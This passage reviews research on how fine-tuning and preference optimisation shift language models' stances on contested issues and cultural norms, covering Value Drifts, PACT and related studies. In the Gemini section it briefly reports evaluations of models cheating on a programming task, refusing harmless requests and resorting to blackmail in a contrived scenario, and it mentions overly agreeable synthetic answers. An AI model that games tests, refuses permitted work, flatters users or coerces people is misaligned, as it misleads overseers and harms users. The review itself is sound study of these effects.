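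BLOOMZ's correlation with Pew survey data also depends on the wording. In *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024), the small BLOOMZ model's correlation ranged from −0.25 with "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" to 0.28 with "ethically right" and "ethically wrong".

The results for the other models in *Exploring Cultural Variations* don't isolate the effect of tuning either, because the paper doesn't compare any of these models with its own base model. The tuned Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 40B matched both surveys fairly well, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.67. The tuned Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero on both, and Dolly, another instruction-tuned model, scored −0.247 on the World Values Survey.

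The related study suggests that compression, the tendency to show smaller differences between societies than surveys measure, exists before tuning. Survey scores had an average variance across countries of 0.075 per topic, compared with 0.013 for scores from the base model GPT-2 Medium. These variances are only roughly comparable because the model's scores come from log-probabilities rather than people's ratings.

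### Contested opinions and everyday norms

Most of these surveys ask about something other than norms. OpinionQA asks how much people worry about losing their jobs, whether organic fruit is healthier and how many of the guns in their homes they keep loaded. A model has no job or gun, so its answer is little evidence of how it judges conduct. A few items do concern acceptability, such as whether a white person may darken their skin for a Halloween costume. Even there, Pew asks what respondents personally think, and someone can disapprove of an act while knowing that most people around them accept it.

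Pollsters also prefer subjects on which people disagree, whereas many everyday norms have wide support. On those norms, narrower answers can raise a model's score. Suppose 95% of people say it is never acceptable to read a friend's diary, 3% say rarely, 1% sometimes and 1% always. The base model from the invented example, which says "never" 35% of the time, would score 0.61 against these answers, and the tuned model, which always says "never", would score 0.97. The same narrowing that lowered the score by 0.28 on unannounced visits would raise it by 0.36 here. A chat model's poor match with opinion polls therefore does not mean that it judges ordinary manners badly.

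## Following a model's stances through training: the Value Drifts study

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues trained models themselves instead of comparing released ones. They trained the same base models with different SFT datasets and preference optimisation methods, and measured the models' stances at checkpoints during training. They conclude that SFT sets a model's stances and that preference optimisation on the usual data does little to change them. Their results support the first claim well but include several exceptions to the second.

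### Questions, stances and two measures of drift

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts on value-related subjects by people in 75 countries. Many of the prompts were statements, such as "I think that abortion should be completely legal", so GPT-4o turned them into questions. Bhatia and colleagues chose 11 topics on which people clearly hold different values, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty, religion and work, and drew 50 questions on each. Most PRISM participants were fluent English speakers from the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, which limits the range of topics.

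At each checkpoint, the model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and the study averaged its probabilities for the three labels. Stance refers to the topic rather than the question, so a "no" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as support for immigration. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 of the answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's for 93%.

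The study describes changes with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of a stance between two checkpoints, $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_{s}(t,t')=v_{t'}(T)_s-v_{t}(T)_s$$

Here $v_t(T)_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$. Drift time measures how early the change came:

$$\eta_{s}(t,t')=\frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

The numerator is the number of training steps until the stance first enters the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. The denominator is the number of training steps between the two checkpoints.

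Suppose 30% of a base model's answers on immigration are neutral, rising to 68% after SFT. The drift magnitude is $0.68-0.30=0.38$. Suppose also that the neutral share peaks at 70%, with a confidence interval from 62% to 78%. If the share is already 65%, within that interval, at the first of 11 checkpoints, the drift time is $1/11=0.09$. The percentages are invented, but 0.38 and 0.09 are the real results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model after SFT on the WildChat dataset.

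A drift time of 0.09 is also about the lowest the study could have recorded, because the WildChat run lasted roughly 6,000 steps and had a checkpoint only every 500. Each step used 128 examples, so the model had changed its answers by the time it had trained on about 64,000 examples, but it may have done so much earlier.

### Two SFT datasets, two sets of stances

Bhatia and colleagues used four base models: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each on WildChat and, separately, on Alpaca, two popular datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. Neither dataset is meant to teach values. The table gives the drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B on six of the topics.

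| Topic | Neutral: WildChat | Neutral: Alpaca | Support: WildChat | Support: Alpaca | Oppose: WildChat | Oppose: Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.73 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Economic and social policy | 0.66 | 0.14 | −0.38 | 0.03 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| Immigration | 0.38 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.15 | −0.26 | −0.15 |
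| Climate change action | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Work and fair labour rights | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.09 |

After training on WildChat, neutral answers increased on all 11 topics, by 0.41 on average. After training on Alpaca, they increased by only 0.02, while support rose by 0.08. The same base model therefore took on different stances depending on which general-purpose dataset was used. WildChat also made the other three base models more neutral on every topic. Alpaca's effect was less uniform. On immigration, for example, it raised Qwen-3-4B's support by just 0.01.

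Given the size of these changes, Llama-3-3B must have supported abortion in at least 30% of its answers before SFT and opposed it in at least 43%, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Training on WildChat replaced most of these answers with neutral ones.

The datasets differ because different models wrote their answers. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides on controversial subjects. Alpaca consists of about 52,000 instructions and answers that text-davinci-003 wrote, starting from 175 human-written examples. In the OpinionQA study, text-davinci-003 was the OpenAI model whose opinions were closest to those of liberal and educated Americans. Bhatia and colleagues link Alpaca's supportive stances to the overly agreeable answers that are common in such synthetic data.

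When asked whether to stop immigration, the base version of Qwen-3-4B answered no and listed the benefits of immigration. It still answered no after fine-tuning on Alpaca. After fine-tuning on WildChat, its answer began "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" and then gave the arguments on both sides.

In both cases, SFT trained a new model to imitate an older chat model, which OpenAI had already tuned with both SFT and preference optimisation. The experiment shows when a stance enters the new model, but the stance may have originated in OpenAI's preference optimisation of the older one.

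GPT-4o also had to label an answer "neutral" whether it weighed the two sides evenly or avoided taking a stance. WildChat's large effect is therefore better evidence that the model learned to withhold its verdict than that it adopted a moderate view of immigration. A model trained this way might still favour one side if it had to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

### How SimPO works

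Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, is the method that Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). Like DPO, it learns from comparisons, but without a reference model. The reward for an answer is simply its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant $\beta$:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

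Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by it keeps the method from favouring short answers, whose total log-probability is usually higher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\big]$$

The number $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer should beat the rejected one. The study set $\beta$ to 2 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. Suppose the preferred answer has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and the rejected one −1.1. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives rewards of −1.8 and −2.2, so the model ranks the answers correctly, but the gap of 0.4 is 0.1 short of the margin. This gives $\sigma(-0.1)=0.475$ and a loss of 0.74. Training keeps widening the gap, even past the margin, but the push weakens as the gap grows.

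DPO rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was in the reference model, so a model can satisfy DPO and still be more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this mismatch as common in DPO and explains that SimPO's reward avoids it. However, nothing in SimPO's loss ties the model to its earlier behaviour, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this leaves a model freer to drift or collapse. One might therefore expect a SimPO-trained model to lose the stances it acquired in SFT more easily than a DPO-trained one.

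### Is the effect of ordinary preference data minimal?

Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback for their main test of preference optimisation. This dataset has about 61,000 pairs of answers rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They started with Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat. Each cell gives the change in support, neutral and opposing answers, in that order.

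| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.05 / −0.05 / 0.01 | 0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | 0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | 0.07 / −0.13 / 0.06 | 0.02 / −0.12 / 0.10 | 0.01 / −0.10 / 0.10 |
| SimPO | 0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | 0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | 0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

"Value Drifts" describes these drifts as minimal or absent, and reports similar results with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The description is fair for abortion, where SFT had raised neutral answers by 0.73 and SimPO reversed only 0.10 of that.

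It does not fit climate change. SFT had made the model's answers more neutral by 0.25, and SimPO reversed almost all of that shift, making them less neutral by 0.24. This did not restore the base model's stances, because support was now 0.24 higher than in the base model and opposition 0.24 lower. On immigration, SimPO reversed a little under half of the shift towards neutrality. PPO reversed about a quarter of the shift on immigration and nearly three quarters on climate change.

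Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases. With only 50 questions per topic, a change of 0.05 could be chance, but a drop in every case probably isn't. One likely reason is that answers score higher in UltraFeedback when they do what the user asked, so an answer that opens by saying it has no opinion may be rated below one that gives an opinion. PPO and SimPO moved the model towards support, whereas DPO mostly either divided the shift between support and opposition or favoured opposition.

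The size of the updates also matters. The learning rate, which scales each change to a model's weights, was $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, $1\times10^{-5}$ for DPO and $5\times10^{-7}$ for PPO and SimPO, making SFT's rate 40 times that of PPO and SimPO. These are common settings, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to practice, but it does not show that SFT would still have the larger effect if the updates were equally large.

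Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to the data. In the standard preference datasets they examined, the two answers in a pair often differed in style or tone but took the same stance. They call the difference in stance the value gap, and when it is small, training does little to shift the model's stance. Preference training can still improve how a model answers, as KTO did for the large Llama model on NormAd.

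### Training on pairs that take opposite sides

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a wide value gap. They selected 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer supporting a given value and another opposing it. For a prompt about handling violent criminals, one answer calls the death penalty just and necessary for the worst crimes, and the other recommends rehabilitation and secure imprisonment. The researchers always labelled the supporting answer as preferred in one experiment and as rejected in another.

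Averaging the results over all 11 topics gives the following gains in the stance that the training rewarded.

| Starting model | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-3-4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-3-4B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
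| A model after Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| A model after Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The last two rows do not name the model because the study lists identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B on every topic after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Two separately trained models would not match exactly, so one set must be a copying error.

Preference optimisation can overturn the stances a model learned during SFT. After SFT on WildChat, Llama-3-3B was neutral on abortion in at least 86% of its answers. DPO training on clearly opposed answers then raised support by 0.84 when it rewarded support, and opposition by 0.90 when it rewarded opposition. This took fewer than 900 training steps.

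Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already favours and only partly shifts the model towards a stance it doesn't favour. Qwen's results fit this conclusion, but Llama's do not. On immigration, Llama's support grew by 0.53 when training rewarded support, and its opposition grew by 0.46 when training rewarded opposition. (The study's discussion labels the 0.46 as support, but its detailed results show that it is opposition.) Over all topics, Llama's gain in opposition was larger than its gain in support.

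Value Drifts explains the pattern it describes by saying that DPO's training signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. However, DPO compares the model with its own starting point, so every pair has the same weight in the loss at the start. The pattern could instead arise because the same change in odds can add more percentage points to a common stance than to a rare one. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by 7.4, a stance that starts at 30% rises to 76%, while one that starts at 3% rises only to 19%.

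PPO hardly changed the stances of the models trained on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger drifts. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because when PPO started from a model trained on Alpaca and rewarded opposition, it increased opposition by 0.36, more than DPO did.

A more likely explanation is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the model rarely takes a side, so PPO has few opposing answers to reward. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model states opinions freely, and some of its answers will oppose the topic. DPO and SimPO don't depend on this because their training pairs already contain an opposing answer. If this is right, SFT sets the model's initial stances and also affects how much PPO can change them later.

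SimPO's small effect could be due to its learning rate, which was one-twentieth of DPO's, rather than its loss function. Varying SimPO's margin made little difference. A fair test would run both methods at several learning rates and compare them at equal gains in answer quality.

Comparing the ordinary and synthetic data raises a further problem for the value-gap explanation. The figures are Llama-3-3B's gains in support after WildChat, and the synthetic training rewarded support.

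| Topic | PPO, UltraFeedback | PPO, synthetic | DPO, UltraFeedback | DPO, synthetic | SimPO, UltraFeedback | SimPO, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Climate change action | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

With DPO, the wider value gap made a very large difference. With PPO, UltraFeedback moved the model further than the data designed to move it, so the value gap doesn't explain that result. With SimPO, the two datasets had about equal results on immigration and climate change. A dataset with a small value gap can therefore still change a model's stances. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so its training runs were much longer, and many small updates may have added up.

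The results on some topics are also hard to interpret because the labels do not suit them. When DPO rewarded answers against racism, Llama's "support" for racism rose by 0.18, and when it rewarded answers in favour of racism, "support" fell by 0.07. GPT-4o probably counted some answers that support action against racism as support for the topic. On family values, "support" rose by about 0.2 whichever side the training rewarded. The opposing answers defended traditional families, which also supports family values. Immigration, abortion and the death penalty don't have this problem, so their results are the most reliable.

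### Training on unrelated tasks

If ordinary instruction data can change a model's stances, other training that isn't about norms might too. Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias* (2024), using 15 older language models, from BERT and GPT-2 to the first 7-billion-parameter Llama. They turned norms written by American online workers for the Moral Stories dataset into prompts such as "It is [blank] to neglect children", with nine wordings for each norm. They counted a model as agreeing with a norm if it gave more probability to words that matched the norm's connotation, positive or negative, than to words with the opposite one.

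The researchers then fine-tuned each model separately on four tasks and repeated the test. Contradictions are cases where a model judged the same act differently under two wordings.

| Training | Agreement with the norms | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 20.6% |
| Judging actions against the norms | 82.7% | 16.8% |
| Detecting hate speech | 73.9% | 21.8% |
| Choosing plausible continuations of everyday scenes | 66.5% | 25.2% |
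| Judging actions against inverted norms | 63.8% | 27.2% |

The third task has no obvious moral content, yet it lowered agreement by 11 points, nearly as much as training on deliberately reversed norms such as "You should park illegally". It also had by far the most training examples, 74,000 compared with 9,000 for hate speech. Agreement may have fallen without any change in the models' moral judgements, because learning a new task with its own answer words can disturb the probabilities of the words that the test compares. The increase in contradictions fits this explanation.

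Training models to detect hate speech against women and immigrants didn't clearly affect the related norms more than others either. On average, agreement with norms against sexism fell by 4.3 points and with norms against racism by 3.9, close to the overall fall of 3.6.

Some models still agreed with most of the original norms after training designed to reverse them. ALBERT answered 92.6% of the questions correctly on the inverted-norm task but still agreed with 80.2% of the original norms. Kiehne and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same task for much longer to see whether it would eventually adopt the reversed norms. Its agreement with the original norms fell from about 84% to 77.5% after five passes through the data and stayed there for another 15. A model can therefore learn to give the answers a task requires without applying them elsewhere. Training made other models inconsistent.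 After one of the tasks, GPT-Neo gave contradictory answers in 76.7% of cases when the wording changed from "Stealing from others is" to "If I were stealing from others that would be".

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), Choenni and colleagues traced shifts in models' cultural values during fine-tuning and examined the content of the fine-tuning text. They fine-tuned models on general texts, such as news and the Bible, and measured the models' values with questions from the World Values Survey. According to *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025), such training can add cultural signals to a model but doesn't reliably move it towards a chosen culture. A developer can't count on Bible text, for instance, to give a model the values of a particular religious society.

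Liu and colleagues had more success with text about social life. They had Llama 3.1 70B play both people in conversations set in particular cultures, such as two colleagues in a teahouse in Suzhou, and label the intention behind each remark. They trained seven smaller chat models on these labelled conversations, without using any survey answers. They tested the models on 44 World Values Survey questions about social values, norms and stereotypes, which the models answered as people from Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan.

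For Llama 3.1 8B, the average KL divergence from the real answers fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Five of the other six models also improved, though Mistral did so by less than 0.005. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse. The improvement varied by country. For Llama, it was largest for Germany, where the divergence fell from 0.67 to 0.49. The instructions for writing the conversations included information from the Inglehart-Welzel map, so the training data were not independent of the survey.

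### SFT-only versions of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, extends the comparison to much larger models and to safety. The researchers applied SFT, using Gemini's usual mixture of examples, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

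The tests covered alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and cheating on a programming task. They also included 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only and released models scored similarly across the tests. Engels and colleagues had not expected this and caution that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

This supports Bhatia and colleagues' main finding in models that people use, although none of the tests covered etiquette or cultural norms. The same question remains about where the traits came from. If earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT examples, as often happens in the industry, SFT could be passing on traits that reinforcement learning first produced.

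A trait can be hard to remove even when developers know it enters during SFT. A follow-up post by the same Google DeepMind team, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly badly. The traits it examines include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. A developer who wanted a model to stop judging some harmless custom as rude might therefore have to do more than delete the examples that call it rude.

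### From public issues to everyday norms

A few of the questions in *Value Drifts* are close to social norm judgements, such as whether it is okay for schools to teach children about different gender identities. Most are about public policy, on which chat models have learned to be unusually cautious. GPT-3.5 often declined to give an opinion on abortion, but it would usually have given a direct answer if asked whether to arrive an hour late for dinner, so SFT on WildChat would probably not make a model neutral about punctuality.

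The differences between topics fit this. Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutral answers by 0.73 on abortion, but by 0.19 on work and 0.14 on racism, where there is more agreement. The comparison is only suggestive, because the model may have been more neutral about work to begin with. Still, there is no reason to expect drift on table manners to be as large as drift on abortion.

How SFT works is more likely to carry over. SFT trains on an example answer about a dinner guest in the same way as one about immigration, so a model should pick up the verdicts in its examples on either subject. The outcome of preference optimisation depends more on the kind of norm. In many pairs of answers about etiquette, both will give the same advice. In pairs about theft or violence, one answer may help the user do harm while the other refuses, so the value gap could be much wider than it is for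 abortion or immigration. Asking the study's checkpoints to judge a few hundred rules of thumb, including some about etiquette and harm, would test both predictions.

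## Choosing between a cultural norm and a personal preference: the PACT study

People who ask about etiquette often know the local rule and would rather not follow it. A guest at a dinner in Korea, for example, may not want to smoke even though everyone else is smoking. A chat model's advice then depends on how it weighs the norm against the guest's wishes, which a test of cultural knowledge can't measure. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) introduced PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), a benchmark for such conflicts. They found that chat tuning moved some model families towards the norm and others towards the preference.

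### One scenario in three versions

PACT's scenarios come from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a larger collection of statements about cultural practices. For each norm, a language model wrote a plausible personal preference that conflicts with it. Every scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, who is affected by the act. The tested model answers "follow culture" or "allow preference" and gives a one-sentence reason.

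In one scenario, a guest (the actor) visits a host (the receiver) in Japan, where people expect visitors to take off their shoes. The benchmark varies who would prefer the shoes to stay on.

| Who holds the preference | The guest | The host | Effect of allowing the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor only | Wants to keep the shoes on | Wants them off | The guest overrides the host's wishes |
| Receiver only | Is ready to take them off | Would rather they stayed on | The guest drops the custom to suit the host |
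| Both | Wants to keep them on | Is happy with that | The custom gives way and neither person minds |

Models allowed the preference far more often when both people shared it. On the NormAd scenarios, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B allowed it in 35% of cases when only the actor held it, 37% when only the receiver did, and 75% when both did. On CultureAtlas, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model allowed it in 9.5% of cases when only the actor held it, 0.8% when only the receiver did, and 61% when both did.

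The 0.8% is odd, because most people would think a guest should keep their shoes on if the host asks them to. The prompt's wording may partly explain the result. The question is whether the actor should follow "their personal preference", but in this version only the receiver has stated a preference.

Borah and colleagues also varied the actor's and receiver's ages and genders, and whether the actor came from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one. This gives 48 versions of each of 6,640 scenarios, or 318,720 in total. Annotators found 96% of a sample of 200 clear and plausible, but they did not check whether the norms were real. For NormAd's 815 neutral stories, whose attached rule is irrelevant, the researchers instructed the model writing the preferences to infer a likely norm, so some of PACT's "cultural expectations" may be guesses.

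### Tuning moved model families in opposite directions

The chat models differed greatly in how often they allowed the preference.

| Chat model | CultureAtlas scenarios | NormAd scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

For the Korean guest, Llama approved of politely declining the cigarette in 97% of cases and Qwen in all of them, while Mistral always had the guest smoke with the group. On average, the reason for a preference made little difference. Models allowed preferences about health, safety, privacy and similar concerns 23.5% of the time, and preferences about minor convenience 24.4% of the time, although the preferences were sorted only by keyword search.

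Llama's chat model shifted the most from its base model towards allowing the personal preference, especially on the NormAd scenarios. Qwen's chat model shifted the same way, but less. DeepSeek's and Mistral's chat models shifted towards the cultural norm.

Borah and colleagues look for an explanation in developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it tuned Llama 3.1 for helpfulness and safety, and a model trained to be helpful may favour a user's stated preference. Tuning that rewards politeness could instead lead a model to follow the norm, since the polite act is usually the one the norm requires. The descriptions of Mistral and DeepSeek mention little beyond additional training on instructions. Borah and colleagues offer this as context for the results and do not claim to have shown a cause.

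The helpfulness explanation does not fit OLMo well. OLMo's tuning included DPO on data like UltraFeedback, which rates answers partly for helpfulness, yet its chat model mostly sides with the norm. It is also unclear whom a helpful model should please, because the person with the preference in PACT is a character in a story rather than the user.

Different training examples could produce opposite shifts even if the developers had the same aims, just as fine-tuning the same base model on WildChat and on Alpaca produced different stances in *Value Drifts*. The developers of these five families used different data at every stage, so PACT can't separate the effect of the tuning method from the effect of the examples.

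### How base models take a forced choice

The measured shifts also depend on the base models' answers, which may have little to do with norms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two base models ignore the scenario. One answers "follow culture" 95% of the time because that option comes first, and the other picks each option half the time. After tuning, both allow the preference in 20% of cases. Tuning would appear to have moved the first model 15 points towards the preference and the second 30 points towards the norm, even though the two chat models behave identically.

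Other experiments suggest that this risk is real. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) asked models questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a white American presenter for a talk on Feng Shui, with "either" as a third option. When one candidate's culture matched the topic, the odds of naming a person were multiplied by about 31 in Mistral 7B's chat model and 2.7 in Llama 3.1 8B's, but barely changed in either base model (a factor of 1.05).

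This doesn't mean they lacked the knowledge. Attention heads carry information between words, and disabling the links between identity and topic in the same few heads weakened the effect in both base and chat models. Floro and Benedetto conclude that the mechanism forms in pre-training.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the survey answers of larger base models often approached an even split whatever the question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out that an even split may also come from a habit of always picking the same position, if researchers present two options in both orders.

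PACT's main prompt always listed the norm first, so a model that tended to choose the first option would have appeared to favour the norm. Borah and colleagues tested separately whether order affected the chat models' answers, using options labelled A and B. When asked what it would do itself, OLMo followed the norm in 42% of cases when the norm was listed first and 88% when it was second. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with 93% when the norm was first and 68% when it was second, and Llama barely changed. The published test does not cover the base models.

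None of this can explain the gap between the chat models. Llama allows the preference in over a third of cases and Mistral almost never does, a difference too large to attribute to how their base models answered. But tuning might have increased a small difference that already existed.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their chat versions on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Mistral 7B's uncertainty over the options fell from 0.68 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy stayed at about 60%. Chat tuning could therefore turn a base model that slightly favours the norm into one that nearly always chooses it, without teaching it anything new about norms.

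Tuning can also strengthen models' preferences in different directions when no value is at stake. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random number and computed the exact probability of each answer. In all 15 pairs of base and chat models, the chat model's choices were less evenly spread, but tuning made the number 17 more likely in ten pairs and less likely in five. Model families can evidently diverge like this even when their developers did not want different results.

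The explanations based on helpfulness and politeness would be more convincing if Llama and Mistral still moved in opposite directions when the base models had solved examples and each option came first half the time.

Chat models from different families share some habits. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, put six chat models into simulated group chats whose members followed an unstated norm and reacted when the model broke it. Average compliance was 99.3% when the group used informal address but only 64.3% when it used formal address. All six models broke the formal norm more often, by 27 to 44 percentage points, so their casual default sometimes overrode the group's norm. SCENE did not include base models, so it can't show whether chat tuning created this default.

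### More latitude for Australians than for Saudis

The share of answers that allowed the preference ranged from 2.7% to 35.2% depending on the receiver's country. Models were more permissive for receivers in Western and Latin American countries, and stricter for those in the Middle East, North Africa and most of Asia. Llama allowed the preference most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Age and gender mattered much less, with differences of about one percentage point.

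One possible reason is that some societies tolerate departures from custom less than others. Another is that the models were trained on more text about individual choice in English-speaking countries and rely on stereotypes for other countries. The scenarios also differ, since those for one country may concern religion and family duty while those for another concern small talk. Testing the same norm under different country names would help separate these causes. Without human answers from most of these countries, we cannot tell whether the models exaggerate the real differences or understate them, as we would expect from compression.

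The comparison between locals and visitors is better controlled, because it changes only where the actor comes from and keeps the scenario and norm the same. Models allowed the preference in about 12% of cases when both people were from the same country, and in up to 17% when the actor was a foreigner. Llama allowed it more often for a Western guest with a Middle Eastern host than for a local guest, but less often than for a Western guest with a Western host. Mistral favoured the norm almost regardless of where the two people came from.

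Visitors plausibly do get more leeway in real life. The difference between countries is more troubling for a user who wants to go against custom at home, because a Saudi would face more pressure to conform than an Australian.

### People agree least about their own country

For the human study, Borah and colleagues recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and collected 4,098 valid judgements on 63 of the NormAd scenarios. For each scenario, participants said what they would personally do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

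What people would do themselves could differ sharply from what they thought appropriate. In one scenario, a host in Brazil offers coffee to a guest who would rather avoid caffeine late in the day. In the group of Brazilians whose answers the study quotes, 20% would accept the coffee, but 80% thought accepting was appropriate. Overall, Brazilians chose the personal preference more often (42%) than they thought appropriate (30%). Americans chose it less often (23%) than they thought appropriate (27%), so individualism does not explain the pattern in any simple way.

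Agreement is the share of participants who chose the more common answer.

| Where the scenario is set | Would follow the norm | Consider following it appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People agreed least about their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with psychology research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others. For example, someone who has attended hundreds of dinners in their own country knows that a rule matters only on some occasions.

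The instructions probably contributed too, because they told participants that one choice followed the local expectation and the other followed the actor's preference. A Brazilian judging a scene in Nepal may have had little other information. High agreement among outsiders is therefore weak evidence that a norm is firm, and a benchmark that uses their labels could make customs look more settled than they are.

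The groups were also small. If each person judged seven scenarios, as the study reports, then about 22 people judged each one, or four or five per country. (Even if each person gave two answers per scenario, that would make only 2,800 judgements, so the published total must include something else.) Chance makes agreement look higher in small groups. If five people each tossed a coin, the more common side would account for 69% of the tosses on average, compared with 75% for two people. The comparison between countries is fair only if the groups were about the same size.

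### Why matching the majority is not enough

Six chat models answered the same two questions as the participants. Someone who asks for advice needs to know how many people ignore a norm, because that helps them judge how serious the consequences of breaking it would be. A model can always pick the majority's answer and still misrepresent how many people ignore the norm. If 60% of people would follow the norm in each of ten scenarios, a model that always follows it matches the majority every time, but its answers don't show that 40% of people would do otherwise.

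Qwen often matched the majority, but it considered the preference appropriate in only 3.4% of scenarios, whereas people did so in about 25% of their answers. Models also sometimes failed to match the majority. When asked about an Argentine bus passenger who is expected to offer their seat but would rather stay comfortable, 73% of people chose remaining seated, but none of the models did.

Llama's overall rate was much closer to people's. It would follow its own preference in 24.4% of scenarios, compared with about 27.4% for the participants, which the study reports as an error of 0.03. For answers given without an assigned nationality, the published errors equal the differences between these overall rates, so a model could score well while allowing preferences in entirely different scenarios from the ones where people do.

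Another measure checks whether a model is less decided where people are more divided:

$$u_i=\max(h_i,\,1-h_i),\qquad v_i=\max(m_i,\,1-m_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the share of people who follow the norm in scenario $i$, and $m_i$ is the share of the model's answers that do so when it answers as people of different nationalities, ages and genders. Agreement among people, $u_i$, and among the model's answers, $v_i$, runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The best correlation between them was 0.24, for the GPT model, so human agreement accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the model's agreement. With so few people per scenario, $u_i$ is imprecise, which would lower the correlation even for a good model. A model's answers may also vary because the persona changes, rather than because the model treats the norm as contested.

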